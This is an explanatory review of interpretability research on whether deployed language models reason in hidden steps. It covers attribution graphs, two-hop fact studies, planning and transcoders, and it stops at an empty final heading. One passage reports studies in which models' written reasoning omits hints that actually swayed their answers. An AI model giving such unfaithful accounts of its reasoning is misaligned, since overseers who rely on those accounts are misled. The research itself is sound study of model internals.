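# Attribution-graph evidence of hidden multi-step reasoning and planning in deployed language models

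## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Its procedure for making predictions isn't written by a programmer but produced by training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions improve. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what that procedure is. Since March 2025, one of their main tools has been the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that lead a model from one prompt to one output. Researchers have used these graphs to argue that models in commercial use take several steps of reasoning, and sometimes plan ahead, without writing out the steps or the plan.

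In the standard example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the word "Austin" when it is given the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic released Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model (one deployed to customers). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the model could reach this answer. It could recall that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is then a bridge entity, an unstated middle fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Or the model could have learned a direct association between the question and "Austin" from a very similar sentence in its training text, a shortcut that skips Texas. Both routes produce the same answer, and a model could use both at once.

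### What happens in a forward pass

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. The models discussed here are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so that at the final word "is" the model can use what it has already computed at "Dallas". The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

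Each part adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, instead of overwriting the vector it receives, and every later part takes its input from that total. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write out the arithmetic for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads (parallel attention units) in each layer. Chinchilla scores possible next tokens by adding up the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers, rescaling the sum and multiplying it by a fixed matrix. A component can therefore affect the answer directly, through its own share of the sum, or indirectly, by changing a later component's input. A hidden Texas step would be an indirect route. An early component would add something that represents Texas, and a later one would use it to add something that favours "Austin".

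A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, ending in a prediction of the next token. To write a sentence, the model adds each new token to the text and runs again. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can follow one another within a pass. The model must also find Texas in an earlier layer than the one that uses it.

In written chain-of-thought reasoning, by contrast, the model prints intermediate text, such as "Dallas is in Texas", which a person can read and which becomes part of the input to later forward passes. These printed steps do not reliably report the hidden ones, so finding out how a model got from Dallas to Austin requires examining its internal activity. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether written reasoning reflects what influences a model's answers by adding hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions.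 According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints swayed the models, but the models' written reasoning frequently left them out. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes another experiment, from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, in which replacing a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task.

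### Features and superposition

That would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the ideal case as an image classifier in which one neuron fires only for red and another only for a left-facing curve. In a language model like that, a researcher could look for the Texas neuron. But real neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

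The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over several neurons. In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread". With three neurons this gains nothing, but a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs. The drawback is interference. If a text mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire and "bread" also appears to be present. The scheme works tolerably because most concepts are absent from most texts, so collisions are uncommon.

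Researchers therefore look for features rather than neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's activity, in effect a pattern across many neurons, that becomes active for a recognisable concept such as "Texas". The features in an attribution graph come from a transcoder, an additional network that researchers train to re-express the model's MLP activity in more readable units. A person then labels each feature after looking at the passages on which it is most active. These labels can overstate how closely a feature matches a concept. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature labelled "God" and warns that such a feature might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label. Lindsey and colleagues call the notion of a feature fuzzy.

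### The retrieval view

Some researchers doubt that language models reason in hidden steps. On the retrieval view, a model answers by finding and adapting stored text or templates, without composing new steps. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls language models "n-gram models on steroids", after an older kind of program that predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. He says they are good at "universal approximate retrieval". The retrieval is approximate, in his argument, because a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, mixing pieces as it goes, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. This is why a model can produce novel text and also why it makes things up.

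His evidence was behavioural. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 30% of a set of planning problems in Blocks World, a standard test domain. When his group disguised the names of the actions and objects, GPT-4's performance collapsed, even though the logical problem stayed the same and conventional planning software has no difficulty with the change. The new names should not have affected a system that was working out the plan.

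GPT-4 is long out of date, so a drop in its score in 2023 is weak evidence of what current models can do. Kambhampati still applies the hypothesis to newer models that write long chains of reasoning. In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that they operate somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching, though he did not dispute that they solve hard problems. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that such a model reasons as a human would.

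*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the sceptics' picture to a more extreme case, "Blockhead", a hypothetical machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in an enormous table. If a model answered the Dallas prompt this way, the question would lead straight to "Austin", and erasing whatever stands for Texas inside the model should not change the answer.

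Approximate retrieval is harder to define precisely, and Kambhampati does not say in his essay what it implies for activity inside a forward pass. A model might retrieve "Dallas is in Texas" and then "the capital of Texas is Austin". It would have composed two steps, contrary to the retrieval view as defined above, yet each step would still be a retrieval. Kambhampati could probably accept that. He distinguishes having the knowledge needed for a plan from assembling it into a plan that works when its parts interfere with each other, and he is mainly sceptical about the assembling. Finding a Texas step would therefore be strong evidence against Blockhead but only modest evidence against his view.

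### The small-model objection

Researchers had good evidence before 2025 that a neural network can learn an algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The model memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs that it was trained on, and much later in training it began to answer nearly all the others correctly.

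They found out how by examining the weights. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities, so adding numbers becomes a rotation. It then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right remainder. The frequency w sets how far around the circle each unit goes. The network uses five main frequencies, whose waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

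In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data did not include the board or the rules. On games outside the training data, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible.

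Both networks were built for an experiment and did a single job in a closed world with exact rules. The small-model objection is that they provide little evidence about a large deployed model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) argues that the evidence for internal models of the world, from Othello and similar cases, comes from transformers trained on narrow domains, and that the broader claim about large language models lacks strong support. She also questions how algorithm-like the Othello network is. A follow-up project by student researchers found that it tracks the board with many local rules, some of which contradict each other. This "bag of heuristics" usually gives the right result. A network with more parameters can store more such rules, which could make an orderly algorithm less necessary.

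Researchers in the field had also raised this problem. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that existing analyses concerned small models "far from the state of the art", so they studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The full model scored 68%, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the rate of guessing. They found 45 components that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the answer, but had less success explaining what those components compute. Their explanation for questions labelled A to D held only partly when the labels were random letters.

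A year later, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reported that the algorithms behind several simple tasks stayed stable across models of different sizes. But the paper noted that its tests covered only tasks that small models can do, in one family of models, and that harder tasks might give different results.

Toy networks have remained useful for checking researchers' own tools, since a tool that can misdescribe a one-layer network can also misdescribe a production model. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies, again with remainders after division by 113. Earlier analyses had found a dense jumble of frequencies in such networks, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. The paper attributes the jumble to the use of a mathematical transform suited to addition. Under the transform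 suited to multiplication, the pattern becomes sparse and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition using logarithms.

### Decoding a concept and changing it

Li and colleagues used probes to look for the Othello board in a network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from that activity, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. Their best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This evidence is observational, meaning it shows that someone can decode the board from the activity. Mitchell was unimpressed at first, because these probes were neural networks and might themselves have reconstructed the board from a compressed record of the moves. She took the result more seriously after Neel Nanda and collaborators reached 99.5% accuracy with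 much simpler probes.

Even a perfect probe cannot establish whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task requires no planning. The Dallas prompt has the same problem, because Dallas and Texas occur together so often in ordinary writing that a model's activity at "Dallas" may well carry a trace of Texas, whether or not anything downstream uses it to find a capital.

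Causal evidence comes from changing a network's activity and observing the effect on its output. Li and colleagues altered the Othello network's activity until the probe's output for one disc changed from white to black, then let the computation continue. They found that such changes could control which moves the network predicted. Another technique, activation patching, copies a component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Researchers can also patch a single connection to separate a component's direct effect from its effect through other components. Interventions can also mislead, because mixing activity from two prompts may create a state that the network would never reach by itself. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that something like this caused one of their stranger results.

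To test the Dallas example, researchers can keep the prompt the same and replace Texas with California inside the model. The answer should change to Sacramento if it depends on a Texas step, but remain Austin if the model relies entirely on a shortcut. When Lindsey and colleagues made this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered "Sacramento".

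## 2024: evidence before attribution graphs

Researchers were already looking for hidden steps in ordinary language models before attribution graphs existed. Most of them used factual questions like the one about Dallas, though Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic. The first hop in such a question is finding the bridge entity, and the second is getting from there to the answer. In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues had found that models often get the combined question wrong even when they can answer for each fact separately. They called this the compositionality gap, and it did not shrink as models grew. The gap could mean that models didn't combine facts internally and reached their correct answers through shortcuts, or that they did combine facts but through a process that often failed.

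### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 45,595 prompts covering 52 types of question. A typical prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. They ran the prompts through three sizes of LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open models.

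For the first hop, they took the vector from one of the model's layers at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and passed it through the model's output step, as if the model had to predict the next token from that layer. They used the probability of "Stevie" to measure how strongly the model was recalling Stevie Wonder. They then compared this with a prompt that pointed to somebody else, either by changing the song to "Thriller" or by changing "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". If the model ignored whom the phrase described, the original prompt would produce the higher recall only half the time.

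For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the full prompt with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They computed which small change to the vector would most increase recall of "Stevie", then checked whether that change brought the two predictions closer together. Chance is again 50%, and a model with random weights scored about 50%. The table gives each model's success rate at its best layer.

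| LLaMA-2 model | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Only the first hop clearly improves with model size. The second-hop test is also lenient, since it counts any movement in the right direction, even if the model answers incorrectly. Yang and colleagues chose it partly to include prompts where the model had the underlying fact wrong.

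The paper's best-known figure is that, for some types of question, the models used the two-hop route in more than 80% of prompts. But a type qualified if both tests succeeded on more than 64% of its prompts, and 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.8. The 80% is therefore roughly a threshold for each hop, and the share of prompts where both hops worked could be well below it. When the test changed the song or its equivalent, 12 of the 52 types qualified in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with only three in the 13-billion-parameter model.

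Over all prompts, both tests succeeded at most 46% of the time in the smallest model, against 25% by chance. This is weaker evidence for a two-step route than the comparison with chance suggests, because the separate success rates, 0.71 and 0.64, multiply to about 0.45, which is the rate expected if the two hops were independent. This is only a rough check, since the two rates peak in neighbouring layers. Yang and colleagues also suggest that their method may underestimate the models, because it tests for one route through one layer at a time and a model may spread the work more widely.

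### When the second hop comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a reason for the weak second hop. They tested six open models, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model they collected prompts it answered correctly and prompts it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately (in this example, "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is").

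They read the models' activity with a method called Patchscopes. It uses a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and ends in a placeholder. Patchscopes replaces the placeholder with a vector from the run being studied, and the model continues the text. If it writes "John Lennon", the vector must have carried information about him. Patchscopes can detect an entity in early layers, where the simpler method of reading off the most likely next token misses it.

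In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which has 40 layers, the researchers could read the intermediate answer, such as John Lennon, at the word "Imagine" or its equivalent in 49% of the correctly answered cases. It first appeared around layer 8 on average. They could read the final answer at the last word of the prompt in 71% of cases, where it first appeared around layer 17. The intermediate answer also appeared before the final one in the other models. When the researchers stopped the last word from attending to "Imagine" in the middle layers, the answer often changed, which suggests that the model passes the result of the first hop to the last word in those layers.

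At the last word, the bridge entity became readable slightly later on average than the answer in three of the six models, including the largest. These averages cover different sets of prompts, so the reversal may mean little, but a later paper, *Layer-Order Inversion*, questions the bridge-then-answer order.

A second hop can fail because it starts too late. Within a forward pass, a transformer cannot return to an earlier layer. If it identifies John Lennon at layer 20, it must look up his spouse in the remaining layers, but that fact may be stored only in earlier ones, where a direct question about Lennon would use it. The model would then have both facts stored and still be unable to combine them. Written reasoning avoids this problem because once the name "John Lennon" is written out, the model processes it from the first layer. In four of the six models, the bridge entity (Lennon in this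 example) appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones, though never by more than three layers on average.

To test the idea, Biran and colleagues took the vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This method, which they call back-patching, gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used, without giving it the bridge entity's identity. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. So in many failures the model contained both the needed fact and the information required to retrieve it, but that information appeared in too late a layer to be used.

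In these percentages, though, a prompt counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs. Some repairs could be luck, and the method can't be used in practice without knowing which pair to pick, as the paper acknowledges. The explanation has some independent support from *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, published by the research group EleutherAI. It measured how much factual knowledge transformers of different sizes can hold, and the results fitted the hypothesis that a transformer must learn each fact twice, once for each hop, to answer two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step.

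### Shortcuts in two-step tests

A model's correct answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence that it reasoned in two hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, illustrate this with an incomplete sentence about where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, which ends with "the country of". A model reasoning in two hops would recall that Johansson was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the 1984 Games. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" occur together in many documents, so a model could have learned to associate them directly. It could also ignore Johansson, because "United States" is a good guess after "the country of".

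Biran and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by dropping any prompt that the model could still answer after they deleted part of it, leaving, for example, "The spouse of Imagine is". This filter removes many guesses, but it doesn't check whether the names at the start and end of the chain had appeared together in training.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried in November 2024 to build a test without shortcuts. They chose combinations of facts that people rarely write about together, such as a person's birth year and that year's Nobel laureate in literature. They removed questions whose wording reveals the bridge entity (for example, "University of Washington" suggests the United States) and questions where a simpler fact leads to the same answer, which left about 100,000. Then they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and discarded every question whose starting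 name and answer appeared together in any document, under any known alias, leaving 7,232 questions.

The companies behind most leading models don't publish their training data, so the researchers searched these documents instead. As a check, they repeated the search on the whole web through Google, and strong results for certain kinds of question held up. They also discarded any question that a model could answer with the starting name missing, and any response in which the model wrote out the intermediate step. They then scored each model only on questions for which it could recall both underlying facts.

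The study covered 41 models. Without writing out their reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the facts correctly in 8.4% of cases and GPT-4o in 7.6%. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it succeeded in 92.8%. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones without written reasoning, but much better with it.

Success rates varied greatly with the type of bridge entity, the missing middle fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 82.6% of the time and GPT-4o 84.5% when it was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. The overall scores are low because years make up 96% of the dataset. Countries account for only 166 questions, mostly about national anthems and numeric country codes, so the high figure comes from a small and unusual sample. Even so, luck or memory can't easily explain it. If a model can name the anthem of the country where a given university is located, and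 the search found no document mentioning both the university and the anthem, the model has probably identified the country as an intermediate step.

It isn't clear why countries are easier. Yang and colleagues speculate that models see more text in which facts about countries appear together or already combined. They also used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found the bridge entity in the model's activity more often when the entity was a country than when it was a year. This suggests that even the first hop often fails when the bridge entity is a year.

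Scores were about three times as high on a version of the test that had the same mix of questions but did not filter out shortcuts. For 85% of the questions in the dataset that Press and colleagues used to measure the compositionality gap, the starting name and answer appeared together in one public corpus. The filter would also remove the Dallas prompt, since Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents.

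The paper's strongest evidence comes from a much weaker model, OLMo 7B. Its developers published its training text in order, so the researchers could confirm that a starting name and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They tracked the model across 557 checkpoints saved during training. In 110 cases, it learned both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. In 13 of these, it also answered the combined question at some point. In 12 of the 13, it learned the separate facts before the combination, as expected if it was composing them.

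### Invented facts and the two-hop curse

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model facts that nobody has written before. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 trios of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They further trained (fine-tuned) four existing models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on these facts. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, and the two facts of a trio were always in separate documents. For 450 of the trios, the training also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, so that the models could learn the task. They tested the models on the other 243.

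The retrieval view predicts that the model will fail when the two facts appear in separate documents. No text the model has seen mentions both Russ and Showing, so a model that only finds and adapts stored text would have no passage linking them to draw on. To answer correctly, the model would have to combine the two facts itself.

The models answered the one-hop questions perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the middle step. When they couldn't, their accuracy on the combined questions was no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the correct city was also no more probable than a city taken at random from the other answers.

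Results improved when the facts appeared together. Models could answer the combined question after training on documents that contained both facts, or without any training if both facts were in the prompt among ten unrelated trios. Balesni and colleagues point out that the first result is weak evidence of composition, because a document with both facts lets the model learn a shortcut that links Russ directly to Showing. They also gave real questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset to nine leading models of the time. Without written reasoning, the models got nothing right in more than half the categories. They concluded that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning".

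The researchers later withdrew that conclusion. The revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025), adds an experiment in which only one of the two facts is invented. For instance, Llama 3 8B was trained on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. To answer who created Nadia's favourite language, the model had to combine the new fact with the old one, and no document could have linked Nadia to Odersky.

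Across 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, well above chance. The revised paper calls this definitive evidence that language models can reason in two hidden steps. The result does rule out a stored answer, which is as much as a behavioural test can be expected to show. But 20% is a modest rate for a model that recalled both facts in roughly two thirds of cases.

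*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* does not explain why two-hop reasoning works with one invented fact but not with two. If the cause were that fine-tuning stores facts differently from ordinary training, a mixture of the two kinds should also cause trouble. Biran and colleagues' explanation, that the second hop happens too late, doesn't settle it either. In one of the paper's experiments, researchers forced the model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, which should have removed that problem, but the model still failed. Adding a training signal that pushed the model to represent the bridge entity partway through didn't help either.

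The paper's guess is based on the bridge entity's two roles, as the output of the first lookup and the input to the second. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce an internal state that makes it print "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the state that results from reading "Hay". These states may be quite different vectors, in which case the second lookup can't use the result of the first.

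Later work supports this. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added a trivial task to the training data, in which the model maps each bridge entity to itself. In artificial settings, this was enough for the model to give correct two-hop answers on new combinations. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) likewise attributes the curse to fine-tuning, which stores a fact in a form the model can use to state the answer but not to look up another fact. According to the paper, a fact stored in a form suited to lookup combines with others more often than the model's existing knowledge does. If that is right, the complete failure of 2024 was mostly due to how fine-tuning adds facts, and it gives little support to the retrieval view.

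The second hop still seems to be the weakest step in hidden recall. Looking back on this research, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between knowing facts and combining them, and notes that later layers often don't use a bridge entity the model has correctly found.

### Computing things for later words

There was less evidence on planning. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much information the activity at one position contains about later words in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York". The researchers copied a single vector from the word "in" into an unrelated run of the model and checked whether that run would also produce "York" after "New". They placed the vector after an artificial prompt optimised to draw out as much of the information as possible.

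At the best layer, this method recovered the model's token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% when guessing from the preceding token alone. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer. So the model's activity at one token contains some information about tokens beyond the next one, at least in this model and on passages where it had predicted the next token correctly.

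But that falls short of planning. To print "New", the model has to know that the answer is New York, so it needs no extra computation to predict "York". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named the two possibilities in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the current word. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the current word, which also happens to be useful later.

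Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing how models learn. During normal training, an error at a later word also adjusts the computation at earlier words, because later positions draw on earlier ones through attention. This could teach a model to prepare for the future. Myopic training removes that part of the adjustment. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but its training doesn't encourage it to store anything there for later use. The difference in performance between a normal model and a myopic one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching improves performance.

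The normally trained network far outperformed the myopic one on an artificial task that calls for preparation. A two-layer transformer read a series of random numbers x, and at each step had to output either the current number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. Such a network is too small to compute ten sines at once, so it helps to compute each one as its number arrives and store it. The normally trained network did this and made very small errors, while the myopic network did little better than always answering zero. The normal network stored the sines even when the sum was required only 1% of the time, which gave each sine about a 90% chance of never being used.

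The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, both ways and measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that follow. The normal model reached 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A version that could not use earlier words reached only 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without any pre-caching, which suggests that GPT-2 relies mostly on breadcrumbs.

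This is weak evidence about larger models. In Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as model size increased. How much a model prepares for later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information a model's activity carries about later tokens. In one setting, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. In another, where solving the problem backwards helps, the activity carried a good deal of information about tokens further ahead.

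Pre-caching is also a much looser idea than planning. A stored sine is prepared for later, but it isn't a decision about what to say. To show that a model plans a sentence, researchers would need to find the representation of a particular future word in the model's activity, then change it and see whether the sentence changes too.

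## March 2025: how an attribution graph is built

To run such a test on a production model, researchers need to know which features are active on a prompt and how those features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a method for finding this out. They published the method alongside its application to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It produces a graph for one prompt and one predicted token, and they treat the graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

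### Transcoders

The main obstacle is the MLP. Suppose a researcher has found a "Dallas" direction before an MLP layer and a "Texas" direction after it. To explain how the layer gets from one to the other, the researcher has to trace the signal through many neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinearity, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so its output isn't proportional to its input. An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a vector into readable features and rebuilds the same vector from them, so it describes what is present at one point in the model but not how the MLP gets from one point to the next.

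A researcher could remove the earlier feature on one input and see whether the later one switches off. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that this shows little about how the two features relate on other inputs. If removing a feature for Polish surnames switches off a later feature in one sentence, English surnames might still activate that later feature in another. There might also be sentences where the Polish surname feature is active and the later one isn't.

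They trained transcoders to get around the problem. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units and uses only a few of them at a time. For an input vector x it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + b′

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and b′ are constants learned in training. Each number in z is the activation of one feature. Every feature has an encoder vector (a row of E), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

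‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared difference penalises any mismatch between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. Penalising it pushes most of them to zero, and λ controls how strongly.

With transcoders in place, the link between two features becomes simple. If feature s is in an earlier layer than feature t, at the same position in the text, then s contributes

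zₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

to the input of t, where dₛ is the decoder vector of s and eₜ the encoder vector of t. Their dot product measures how well what s writes matches what t responds to. It comes from the trained weights alone and is the same for every prompt. Only zₛ, the activation of s, changes with the prompt.

A researcher can therefore learn something about a feature without looking at example texts. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on that feature. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

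Transcoder features were also about as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The largest model they used had 1.4 billion parameters.

### Features that write to later layers

Giving each layer its own transcoder tends to produce long, repetitive graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. This probably happens because models rewrite information to keep it available. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer and the model rescales them before using them, so older information fades unless later layers write it again. With separate transcoders, each rewriting appears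 as another feature.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent all this with one feature. The feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and then outputs the input unchanged. The CLT rebuilds the MLP output of layer ℓ, written ŷ(ℓ), from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

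ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The matrix D(2→ℓ), for example, contains what each layer-2 feature adds to the MLP output of layer ℓ. Researchers train all layers of the CLT together, on the loss

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where y(ℓ) is the real MLP output. The first sum runs over layers and measures reconstruction error. The other runs over all features i and penalises activity, with dᵢ standing for all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end, and λ and c for constants that the researchers choose. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a technical blog post that rebuilds the method in a toy network, explains the unusual form of this penalty. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ stops the CLT from escaping the penalty with tiny activations and huge decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty falls mainly on a feature being active at all, and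 hardly increases when an active feature becomes stronger.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues also trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model, which they used to develop much of the method. The extra decoder vectors add a lot of computation to training. Ameisen's team estimates that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

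In return, paths through the graph are shorter, averaging 2.3 steps from input to output on the Copenhagen prompt with a CLT, compared with 3.7 with separate transcoders. But if the original model does strengthen "Copenhagen" over several layers, the CLT's graph is unfaithful to the model because it hides that process.

### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues next replaced the original model's MLP layers with the CLT and left the attention layers unchanged. At each MLP layer, this replacement model computes the CLT features for that layer and passes on ŷ(ℓ) instead of the output the original neurons would have produced. It often predicts the same next token as the original model, but far from always, because small reconstruction errors in early layers distort the input to later ones.

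They therefore build a more exact version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity. At every layer and text position, they then add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from each earlier one, at their recorded values. Finally, they fix normalisation, the rescaling of vectors inside the model, by dividing by the recorded numbers instead of computing new ones.

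The local replacement model now reproduces the original's activity and output on that prompt exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the CLT is any good. A CLT that had learned nothing would also match, because the error terms would supply every MLP output in full. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but can diverge from it further away. The local model and the original may likewise respond differently once a researcher changes a feature.

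The construction makes each feature's direct effect on the inputs of later features linear. With attention and normalisation fixed, doubling a feature's activation doubles that effect, and the effects of several features add up. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold.

Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph can show that information about Dallas moved to the last word of the prompt, but not why the model attended to Dallas. A later update in Transformer Circuits Thread aimed to address this limitation.

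### Nodes and edges

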